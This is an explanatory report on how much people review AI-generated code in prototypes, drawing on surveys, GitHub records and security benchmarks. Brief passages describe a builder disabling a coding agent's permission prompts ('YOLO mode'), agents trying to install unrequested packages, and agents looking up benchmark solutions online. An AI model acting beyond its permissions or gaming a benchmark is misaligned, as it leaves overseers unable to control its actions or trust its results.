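# Human oversight of AI-generated code in rapid prototyping: review practices and the move from prototype to production

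## What is an AI-built prototype, and when does it count as a production system?

An AI-built prototype is working software that someone makes by describing it to an AI system, usually to test an idea or show it to other people. The AI system writes the code, and the person runs the program, looks at what it does and asks for changes. The prototype generally lacks some qualities of a finished system, such as protection against attackers or the capacity to serve many users at once. It counts as a production system once people depend on it or it holds real data, whatever its makers call it.

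Promotion is the step when a prototype becomes a production system. A manager may approve this step, or a builder may just send a link to a few colleagues, who come to rely on the prototype. Human oversight of the code covers whatever people do, before or after promotion, to find out whether the software is fit for its use.

### Vibe coding and the range of oversight

The best-known name for building software this way is vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led AI work at Tesla, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading the diffs, which list the lines added and removed. He pasted error messages back in without comment. When the AI couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but the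 term was later used more broadly. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the practice, reports that the post drew about 4.5 million views. Collins English Dictionary made the term its word of the year for 2025.

In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected within weeks that people were stretching "vibe coding" to cover all programming with AI help. He reserved the term for building software with a large language model (an AI system that generates text, including code) "without reviewing the code it writes". If a programmer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, Willison calls that software development, whatever part the model played.

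This boundary defines two clear extremes, with many practices between them. A builder may read only the files that handle logins and payments, read the AI's summary of a change instead of the change itself, or read nothing and rely on tests that the same AI wrote. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison reported with some discomfort that by May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line his coding agent wrote, even for production work. He reasoned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets routine jobs right, and that as an engineering manager he never read every line from neighbouring teams either. But he acknowledged that, unlike a human team, Claude Code can't be accountable for its mistakes and has no reputation to lose. He added that each time unread code turns out fine, the risk grows that he will trust the model at the wrong moment.

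Several people have tried to distinguish careful AI-assisted programming from vibe coding by giving it its own name. Willison proposed "vibe engineering" in an October 2025 post of that title, for the harder work of building production software with AI tools. Karpathy offered "agentic engineering" in February 2026, as The Hans India reported in *Karpathy Says “Vibe Coding” Is Fading*. The same month, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) complained in *Agentic Engineering* that "vibe coding" had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight. It is therefore safer to ask how much of a program's code somebody read than which name its builder prefers.

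Oversight also varies independently of skill. Karpathy could have read his code but chose not to. Michels and colleagues describe a developer, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they wrote. A shop owner who has never programmed also leaves her code unread, but because she can't understand it.

### How the tools work

Vibe coding is a loop. The person types a description of a program, such as a page where volunteers sign up for shifts. The model generates the files and the tool runs them. The person tries the program and types the next request, which might be to correct the dates, add a login or make a button bigger. The model then revises the files. The person judges the program by what appears on the screen, so they have no reason to ask for a repair if an ordinary user would never see the fault there, as with a database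 that strangers can read.

App builders such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt.new and Vercel's v0 provide this loop through a website. A person with no programming background describes an application, and the builder generates it, runs it in a sandbox (an enclosed environment) and shows it at a web address. The builder usually has a publish button.

Coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work inside a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. An agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or needs a human. The agent therefore does part of the work of running and judging the code, and the person may look only at the end result. The instructions, tools and checks around the model are called the agent harness. A harness might, for example, block the agent from accessing live data.

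The type of tool doesn't determine how much oversight there is. Michels and colleagues don't count work in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, as vibe coding in the strict sense, because its users stay involved and review what the AI produces. But Cursor is the tool Karpathy named when he coined the term "vibe coding".

### The checks in an ordinary engineering team

In a conventional team, a programmer proposes a change to the shared codebase by opening a pull request, which shows exactly which lines differ. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before the team accepts it. Automated checks run alongside the review and give a pass or a fail. A test is a check that runs part of the software and compares the result with the correct one, such as whether a £10 refund lowers the balance by £10. A security scanner searches the code or probes the running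 application for known kinds of weakness. A release gate is a point that software cannot pass until named checks or approvals are complete.

A prototype often meets none of these. Hardening means adding the security, error handling, tests and monitoring that the prototype lacks. Handoff means transferring it from the builder to the engineers who will own it.

Much of the security work concerns access control, the rules that determine which user may see or change which data. These rules have to be checked on the server, the operator's machine, because visitors control everything that happens in their own browsers, and a visitor with some technical knowledge can skip a check that runs only there. *Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) gives the example of a subscription service that works perfectly in a demonstration but checks whether a user has paid only in the browser's code. Row-level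 security puts access rules into the database itself, which applies them to each row so that, for example, patients can get only their own records. A secret key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, often to a service that charges by use. A key in browser code is easy to find, and anyone who finds it can run up the owner's bill.

### Throwaway and evolutionary prototypes

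Programmers were arguing about what to do with prototypes long before AI wrote any. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system. He compared software projects with chemical engineering, where engineers build a pilot plant between the laboratory and the factory. They might test a method of desalting water at 10,000 gallons a day before trying it at 2,000,000. Software projects skipped this step and promised customers the first thing they built, which was usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use. Since the builders would have to redesign it anyway, Brooks thought they could only choose between planning a throwaway version and delivering one to customers. He advised them to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow," because delivering it gains time but makes users miserable, distracts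 the builders during the redesign and gives the product a bad reputation.

The computer scientist Christiane Floyd (1984), in *A Systematic Look at Prototyping*, sorted prototyping by its purpose, in a classification that Lichter (1995), in *Rapid Prototyping as a Structured Methodology*, later set out for engineers at the industrial firm ABB:

- Exploratory prototyping is for cases where the problem itself is unclear. Developers try a range of designs with users to learn what the system should do.
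- Experimental prototyping tests whether a proposed technical solution is suitable and feasible.
- Evolutionary prototyping is a continuous process, in which developers keep adapting a system as the organisation around it changes.

Developers discard a throwaway prototype once they have learned what they need from it, and they improve an evolutionary one until it becomes the product. UMSL's *Information Systems*, a set of university course notes, lists this choice as the last step of prototyping and calls it "further use". In the same notes, builders disregard the validity of data during construction, which is reasonable as long as someone later makes that choice.

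In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* (1995), Brooks called his earlier advice "too simplistic" because it assumed that a team builds a whole system in one pass and lets users try it at the end. The team therefore pays for the full construction before learning that the system is awkward, slow or open to abuse. He now preferred to grow software in increments. The team starts with a skeleton that runs but does nothing, then adds one function at a time and tests each new piece against all the earlier test cases, so that a working system exists at every stage. He reported that one team at Microsoft rebuilt its product every night and stopped all other work if the build broke.

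On the surface, vibe coding looks a lot like evolutionary prototyping, because the program runs from the first minute and grows one request at a time. But Brooks attached the condition that diligent builders have a debugged and tested system at each stage, and a builder who only watches the screen hasn't met it. A throwaway prototype needs no hardening if people really do throw it away, and an evolutionary prototype can safely become the product if its builders test it as it grows. The problem arises when people build software to the standard of a throwaway, then keep it as if it had been tested at each stage.

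### Production status depends on use

For oversight, it makes more sense to define a production system by its use than by its quality. Under a quality-based definition, an application that is unfit for its users but has them anyway would not count as a product, even though it is the application most in need of checking. Brooks came close to a quality-based definition in 1995, when he wrote that a shippable product is defined by having a useful set of functions and by "the belief that it works robustly". That definition makes sense for a team deciding when to ship. Lichter used the term "pilot system" for a prototype that people actually use in the application area, as the core of the system.

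The use of a prototype can change greatly while its code stays the same, as in this invented example. A parent at a swimming club spends a Saturday making an attendance page with an AI app builder. The page has a list of swimmers, a notes field, a login for coaches and a button that emails every address on the list. The login keeps strangers from seeing the list on the page, but the database has no row-level security and returns data to anyone who sends it a request. Nobody reads the code, and nobody changes it after that Saturday.

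| When | Who relies on it | What data it holds | What it can change | What a stranger could read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Saturday | Nobody | Ten invented swimmers | Nothing that matters | Invented names |
| Week 2 | Nobody yet; three coaches try it beside the paper register | Names and squads of 60 children | The trial list | Real children's names |
| Week 6 | All the coaches; the paper register is gone | The same, plus allergies, asthma and parents' email addresses | The club's only attendance record, and what every parent receives by email | Children's medical notes |

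By week 6 this is a production system, though the parent may well still call it a prototype. It arguably became one in week 2, when the first real names went in. The columns can also change independently. Even if the parent had fixed the database on the first day, a page failure during an evening session in week 6 would leave the coaches with no list of who was in the pool.

Willison uses similar questions to judge when vibe coding is acceptable. He asks whether a bug could hurt somebody, whether the software handles secret keys or private data, and whether it can spend money. He also suggests that beginners consult someone more experienced before sharing what they have made. A household budgeting tool with one user is a borderline case. It holds real data, which strictly makes it a production system, but Willison would let its maker go ahead because a bug would hurt nobody else. Whether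 to call such a tool a production system is partly a matter of choice, but much less so once other people's information is involved. An organisation that reviews only what its staff label "production" will miss the swimming club's page.

### What AI changed

Cito and Bork acknowledge that people have always mistaken prototypes for finished products, but argue that AI has made the mistake easier and more dangerous. Older prototypes were often sketches or partial simulations with polished interfaces. An AI-built prototype can run in the cloud, take payments and serve real users, so it can seem finished in how it works as well as how it looks.

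Cito and Bork's central point is that engineers who built prototypes generally knew which risks they had chosen to accept, while many non-engineers who now build with AI do not. The engineers knew that they had put off checking the data people typed in, or had done nothing yet about security, and this knowledge gave some protection even when a manager wanted to ship early. Many people who now build with AI assume a program is correct if it runs, so they take on the same risks without realizing it.

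Moving a prototype onto real servers used to take time and effort, which gave someone a chance to ask whether it was ready. Hosting platforms now let a builder go from generating code to deploying it for users in one continuous step, within days or hours, and nothing in that step forces anyone to decide whether the code needs hardening.

Cito and Bork illustrate this with Leonel Acevedo, a non-technical founder who built a subscription service with Cursor in early 2025 and won paying customers. He then reported that people were bypassing the subscription, using up his keys and writing junk into his database. Cito and Bork rightly present the case as an anecdote, since it can't show how common such failures are. The claim about what engineers used to know also rests on experience rather than measurement. Brooks complained in 1975 that project after project promised customers the first thing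 built, which is a reason to doubt that this knowledge ever protected users much. The argument about the loss of the delay seems stronger, because that loss follows from how the tools work and affects experts and beginners alike.

Experienced programmers may have this gap in knowledge too. Willison used to take a long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests as signs that a programmer had taken care over a project. He can now produce all of them in half an hour, and says he can't tell by looking whether the result is good, even in his own projects. He instead trusts software that somebody has used, ideally every day for a couple of weeks. That is sensible for a personal tool, but if the software holds other people's data, those two weeks of use would already have made it a production system.

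## How much of a prototype's AI-generated code do people review?

Researchers have studied how much AI-generated code people review by asking builders about their habits, watching them work, and counting the reviews recorded on GitHub. Professional programmers mostly report checking the code, especially when they know the subject. People without programming training report checking less often. The GitHub records show less human review than the professionals' answers suggest, but they cover shared projects, which most prototypes never become.

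The amount of review varies widely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) draws on 266 academic and practitioner sources, dated up to September 2026, that describe everything from no review to structured validation with tests and human reviewers. Because of this variation, the paper leaves the amount of review out of its minimum definition of vibe coding. Much of this literature is opinion or personal testimony. Of the 146 sources that deal directly with vibe coding, only 58 are empirical studies or evaluations of tools.

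### People without programming training

For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026 through Prolific, an online panel, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. They asked how often participants checked AI-generated code before using it, on a scale from "never" to "always". About 45% of professionals chose "always", and about 45% of novices chose "often". Non-developers leaned towards the less frequent answers and were the only group in which anyone chose "never".

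The survey measured how often people say they check AI-generated code, but not how much of it they read. Someone who can't read code may count trying out the buttons as "checking", while a professional may mean reading every changed line. Another item asked people whether they "test or review" the code carefully before using it, which covers both activities, and the typical answer in all three groups was "agree". The groups also didn't differ significantly on whether they ran code without checking it first.

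Programming practice seems to explain the difference better than the group labels. In a second analysis, Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how many hours a week people spent vibe coding, how long they had been doing it, and how much they programmed without it. Group membership then no longer predicted how often people checked, but those who programmed more without vibe coding checked more often. Nearly half of the non-developers (46%) never programmed without AI.

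Non-developers rated the quality of AI-generated code about the same as the other two groups did, and all three tended to agree that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. However, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another fix instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Warning them that AI makes mistakes would probably change little, since they already believe it.

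In an earlier study, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the same three researchers collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forum posts, articles and similar sources. Of these accounts, 132 concerned checking:

- 36% described skipping tests and review.
- 29% described testing or editing by hand.
- 18% described trusting the code without verifying it.
- 10% described asking the AI to find its own mistakes.

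The remaining accounts fell into smaller categories. These are shares of quotations, not people, because one article could supply several accounts and some came from reporters describing what others did. The researchers excluded experienced developers who oversaw the AI's work carefully, so the 36% is probably too high for AI-assisted programming in general.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 YouTube videos, seven of which showed coding sessions, with about 16 hours of work and 254 prompts. In three of the seven sessions, the builder never read the code. Two of these builders had no formal training as programmers, and the third was a professional making a 3D game who admitted to not knowing enough about game engines. One of the untrained builders worked for almost five hours without opening a file and sent 31 prompts in a row containing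 only error messages.

Five of the seven builders accepted every change the AI proposed, but two of those five did read code, so accepting everything is a poor sign of whether someone read the code. The streamers were also performing for an audience. One announced "let's go ahead and accept all without even reading", but Chou and colleagues recorded the same person reading code during the session.

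Programmers also often read generated code only partially. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed more than eight hours of similar video for *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence* and found that programmers scanned the generated code quickly, then tested the application. A quick scan might catch a missing file or a strange function name, but a missing access rule is harder to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

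### Product teams

Designers and product managers often work beside engineers, so they have somebody to ask. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 people in May and June 2025, including designers, software engineers, product managers, user researchers and founders. Nine worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Li and colleagues found a workflow with four stages:

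1. People set out the problem and gather material such as sketches and screenshots.
2. The AI generates a prototype, and they refine it through small, specific requests.
3. They debug and edit the code by hand.
4. They test the result and judge whether it is ready for wider use.

People often return to an earlier stage, for instance when a test reveals a fault. In the final stage, they test mainly by clicking through the prototype's screens to check that it looks right and behaves correctly. They read the code mostly in the third stage, where several interviewees insisted that somebody has to understand it. One said that Cursor sometimes produces lines that do nothing, so a team always needs someone who knows the codebase.

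In several of these accounts, people start reading the code when something visibly goes wrong. A designer described stepping in to understand the code when the AI failed. A product manager would sometimes type "error", let Cursor propose a repair, and then check the repair. Reviewing code in response to visible failures is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives less protection against faults that cause no visible trouble, such as the open database behind the swimming club's attendance page.

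The interviewees' trust in AI fell as their work got closer to production. They were comfortable using it for page layouts and early prototypes, but much less comfortable using it for logins, databases and systems with many users. One product manager at a large company could see that an app's interface was fine but refused to release the app to a big audience, because "it hasn't been through any real security checks or code reviews".

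That refusal is a partial answer to Cito and Bork's worry that non-engineers don't know which risks they are taking, because this manager knew exactly which checks were missing. But employees of a large company can see that its engineers review code, while a shop owner working alone may not know that code review exists. The manager's restraint was also voluntary, and another interviewee complained that nothing would stop bad AI code before it reached the system.

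We can't tell from the interviews how common these practices are. Li and colleagues presented much of the checking as best practice and didn't measure how often people did it. They also defined vibe coding broadly enough to include human debugging and verification, so their account contains more code reading than one based on Karpathy's definition would.

### Professional developers

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. Each observed developer worked with a coding agent for 45 minutes on a task they chose, while thinking aloud.

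Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine knew their subjects well. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. Two of them turned down extra software packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger to find faults. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain how the existing program worked.

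Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control their agents and don't vibe code. The nine developers who reviewed everything fit that description. The other three are harder to classify, because they actively supervised the agent but may not have read its code, which Willison would call vibe coding. Like the professional making a 3D game in Chou and colleagues' videos, they had general programming experience but lacked knowledge of the particular task. People often prototype in subjects they don't know, and they seem to read less of the code when they know less about the subject, even if they are experienced programmers.

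The observations may also overstate how carefully developers usually review code, since explaining their work to a researcher gives them a reason to read more closely than they would alone. The models they used, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are now old, and developers may read less as agents improve. Willison was already reading less by May 2026.

Huang and colleagues asked survey respondents how often they felt they had to change the agent's code, and the average answer was midway between "never" and "always". This doesn't measure how much code they reviewed, since a developer can read all of it without changing any. The respondents were likely to be keen on AI, because they were drawn from GitHub users who had been active around AI projects, and only 249 of the 4,141 invited responded. Even in this group, nobody considered agents suitable for working entirely on their own.

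The respondents were more relaxed about prototypes. Twelve described agents as suitable for prototypes or small projects, and none disagreed. One said that a prototype of about 2,000 lines could be vibe coded efficiently. A developer may therefore read every line of a payment system but not review the code for a demo, and survey questions about "AI-generated code" in general would not show this difference.

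Figures on trust also don't show how much code people review. Fawzy and colleagues report that in the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, but only 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of the output. Someone who distrusts the code may read it carefully or just decide it is good enough for a demonstration.

### What GitHub records show

In *Vibe coding case study*, the software engineer ezyang (2025) called vibe coding a bad match for established projects, where code review is standard practice. Coding agents now open many pull requests on such projects. If a project accepts one, someone merges it into the shared codebase. GitHub records the merge and any reviews and comments.

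AIDev is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Researchers often use a subset with fuller review records. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes this subset as 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects, each starred (bookmarked) by at least 100 GitHub users. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests and Claude Code just over 1%, so results for the whole subset mostly describe Codex.

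Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews on these pull requests. They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects where the dataset had both. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | At least one human reviewer |
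| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-written, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human-written, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Only about one in six agent-written pull requests had a human reviewer. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the human-written ones were about as likely to have a human reviewer, which suggests that people don't neglect code just because an AI wrote it. The larger difference is between projects. In projects for which the dataset had only agent-written pull requests, about 74% of those pull requests had no recorded review.

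Human reviewers also commented differently on agent-written and human-written pull requests. In projects with both kinds, 26% of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review included short notes such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a person recorded as a reviewer may have read very little.

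However, the records don't include reading that leaves no trace. The developer who asked the agent for a change may have read all of it before opening the pull request. The dataset also includes pull requests that projects never accepted, so 61% is not the share of agent-written code that these projects accepted without review.

### Why a merge doesn't prove that someone read the code

Many studies report how often projects merge agent-written pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in the tool's first two months, from February to April 2025, with 567 that the same people had made in the same projects without an agent.

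| | Claude Code | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without further changes, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |

A high merge rate is weak evidence of human review because merging can take a single click, and the person who clicks may have relied on the tests or the AI's summary. When a pull request is merged without further changes, a reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have read it. The other 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests were revised before merging, which is better evidence that someone paid attention. Almost half of those revisions involved bug fixes, but a failed automated check could have prompted the change.

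*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests, including their discussions and later edits. Of the merged ones, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement, meaning a person gave feedback that led to changes or edited the code directly. Projects merged work from Codex and Cursor without any interaction more often than work from Copilot and Devin, which tended to be used in projects with more formal procedures. The difference may reflect where people use each agent more than the code it writes.

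Some projects review most changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software faster. In five projects, 89% of the agent-written changes and 95% of the human-written ones received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. These projects were stricter about approval for agent-written changes, merging only 12% of those without another account's approval, compared with 61% of such human-written changes. When a human-written change was merged without that approval, the author usually merged it.

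In these five projects, a merge was better evidence of outside approval when an agent's account had opened the pull request. An agent's code could be merged without that approval if a developer submits it under their own name. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a deletion in the crewAI project that stalled under a bot account but went through under a human author.

When people do review AI-generated code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the reviewers found the important faults.

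All these figures come from projects with a public codebase and some way of accepting changes. Someone who builds an application with Lovable and publishes it may never open a pull request, so there is no review to count. The GitHub figures probably overstate how much review such a prototype gets.

### Letting an agent act without approval

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command on the user's computer. One of the untrained builders whom Chou and colleagues watched turned these requests off in Claude Code, using what users call "YOLO mode." This was one person in seven sessions, so it can't show how common the habit is.

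Whether developers automatically approve an agent's actions is separate from whether they read its code. A developer could let an agent work alone for an hour and then read every line it changed, or approve each command by reflex and never open a file. Permission requests mainly protect against harmful actions during the work, such as deleting files, while reading the finished code protects the people who will use it. A prototype builder who plans to throw the code away still has a reason to keep permission requests on, because the agent may have access to important files.

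### When it is reasonable to leave code unread

The benefit of reviewing code depends on how long people will use the code and what it could damage. Suppose a designer makes ten versions of a booking page to find out which one customers understand, and a careful review takes two hours per version. Reviewing all ten would take 20 hours, including 18 spent on code the designer is about to delete. It makes more sense to test the ten versions with invented bookings, choose one, and then either review it or have an engineer rebuild it.

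This reasoning holds only while the prototype has no real data, secret keys or users who depend on it. It also assumes that the builder will throw most versions away, which is doubtful. Some people in the videos called their code disposable, but Chou and colleagues found that all seven builders in the coding sessions kept refining their first version instead of asking the AI for alternatives. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, nine of the 54 non-developers had used vibe coding for production work and five for prototypes or demonstrations.

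A builder who keeps refining one version also adds more unread code with every request. If they leave the review until just before the prototype moves to production, the reviewer has to understand weeks of changes at once, and the builder may not be able to explain any of them.

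## Does human review find the faults, and can it keep pace?

People who review AI-written code catch problems that automated tests miss, but few experiments have measured how many they catch. Those experiments use small pieces of code, whereas an AI-built prototype can have thousands of lines. One careful reading of a typical prototype could take half a week to a week of full-time work, so teams are looking for ways to read less, including having another AI do the review.

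### Working, acceptable and secure code

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, may reject a change that passes every test. They may also accept a change that contains a security flaw. Researchers have measured test results, maintainer approval and security separately, and AI-written code does much better on tests than on the other two.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgement. It used changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the change passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of the AI-written changes and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that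 the projects had merged, and they were not told which changes were human-written.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

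The study doesn't show the best that agents could do, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated most of the rest as nearly ready. One person's approval is therefore a noisy measure of quality, even for small changes by human programmers.

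Newer models do better but still make mistakes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers of 36 projects to write down what they would require before merging a change. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a warning through a new logging function and the remaining lines through the old route. Users would see the right text, but a later change to the new function could split the warning in two.

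Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks in June 2026. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the equivalent set in version 1.1, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Cognition revised the benchmark between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the new version gives zero to agents that look up the solution online. In both versions, tests and a language model apply the maintainers' written requirements, so a good score doesn't mean a maintainer read and approved the change.

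For security, the most useful benchmark is SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. It has 186 tasks, which they made as follows:

1. They found a change in which programmers had repaired a security flaw in an open-source project.
2. They went back to the version just before the repair and deleted the feature that contained the flaw.
3. They asked a coding agent to write the feature again, from a description that didn't mention the security problem.
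4. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether the flaw had returned.

The best-performing combination, Claude 4 Sonnet with the SWE-agent harness, produced a working feature in 57% of tasks and a working, secure one in 11.8%. About four in five of its working features were vulnerable.

*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task that shows how this happens. Home Assistant, a home-automation system, can display its error log. The original code served the log as a public file, without a login check, so anyone on the network could read it. The owner sees the same log with or without the check, and a test that only verifies that the log appears passes either way.

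Compagna works at Endor Labs, which sells security tools and runs an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with later scores from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026). Some of the shares in the last column are calculated from the other two.

| Model and tool | Date of result | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working changes |
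| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The improvement within a year is large, but 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working changes still contained the flaw. Endor Labs also discounts solutions it thinks a model remembered from training. Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) reports 17 confirmed cases for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

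Every task comes from a place where a human programmer once made the mistake being tested for, so the original human code would score zero on security, and these percentages don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure. But the results show that passing tests is weak evidence of security, even for recent models. Warning the agent only partly solves the problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked agents to identify likely weaknesses first, or told them which type of weakness to avoid, the code became more secure but the share of working features fell by about seven percentage points.

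### Experiments on people who review AI-written code

A human reviewer might notice these flaws if tests miss them, but very few experiments have checked. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares the closest experiments, none of which asked reviewers to find the faults in a whole AI-built application.

The largest study is by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some correct and some wrong. The researchers varied how complex the code was and whether a label named a human or an AI as its author. The label made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Leaving a prototype's review until the end may therefore let more faults through if the code has grown more complex by then.

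Tang and colleagues found that labelling code as AI-written can help reviewers. In their laboratory study, 28 participants checked and repaired AI-written code, and those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the participants could not reliably recognise AI-written code without a label. But it warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label if nearly every change carries one, which is normal in a vibe-coded project.

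An older eye-tracking study by Huang and colleagues (not the group that observed professional developers) found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. The label referred to an automated repair tool from before large language models, so the students may have had good reasons for doubt that no longer apply.

The clearest evidence of over-trust comes from a study of people writing code. Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more confident that it was secure. A prototype's builder is often its only reviewer, so this result may be more relevant to prototypes than an experiment on professional reviewers.

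Reviewers themselves report being careful. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review AI-written and human-written pull requests:

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would block approval while doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Consider working through the critical cases themselves to be sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
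| Would pause a review because nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' experiment, in which the AI label had no clear effect. People may overestimate their own caution, or they may be more cautious with a whole pull request than with the short revisions in the experiment. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of the faults in AI-written code a competent person finds.

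### How long a careful reading takes

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited some of them for security. The median application had 8,254 lines, written over about eight days.

If a reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour, one careful reading of the 8,254 lines takes about 21 to 41 hours. To keep up, a builder would have to read about 1,000 lines a day, which would take two and a half to five hours.

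The reading rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the code and the reader. An experienced reviewer could skim hundreds of lines of page layout, but might spend an hour on twenty lines that control who can see a medical record. At 100 lines an hour, the reading would take 83 hours. The corpus also excludes applications with fewer than 500 lines, so many weekend prototypes would take less time. But the calculation covers only one reading of the finished code, and leaves out time for discussing problems, checking repairs or rereading the code after the next week of prompts.

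Haynes made a similar calculation in dollars. Fable 5.1's run on the Endor Labs benchmark cost $672 in computing and produced 156 working changes. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each change, the review costs about $7,800. The engineer has to read all 156 because there is no way to know in advance which 67 are secure. The reference solutions in SusVibes average 175 lines, so half an hour per change means reviewing about 350 lines an hour, close to the top of the range above.

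This comparison depends on assumed review times, and Endor Labs benefits if human review looks expensive. It also assumes that half an hour of reading would reveal the flaw, which the experiments haven't established. But the basic point is sound. As models get cheaper and faster, the cost of producing code falls while the cost of reading it stays about the same.

### What records from companies and projects show

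AI has clearly increased the amount of code in some projects, at least for a while. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite research on 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. They also cite telemetry (automatic records from developers' tools) covering more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer reviewing each pull request.

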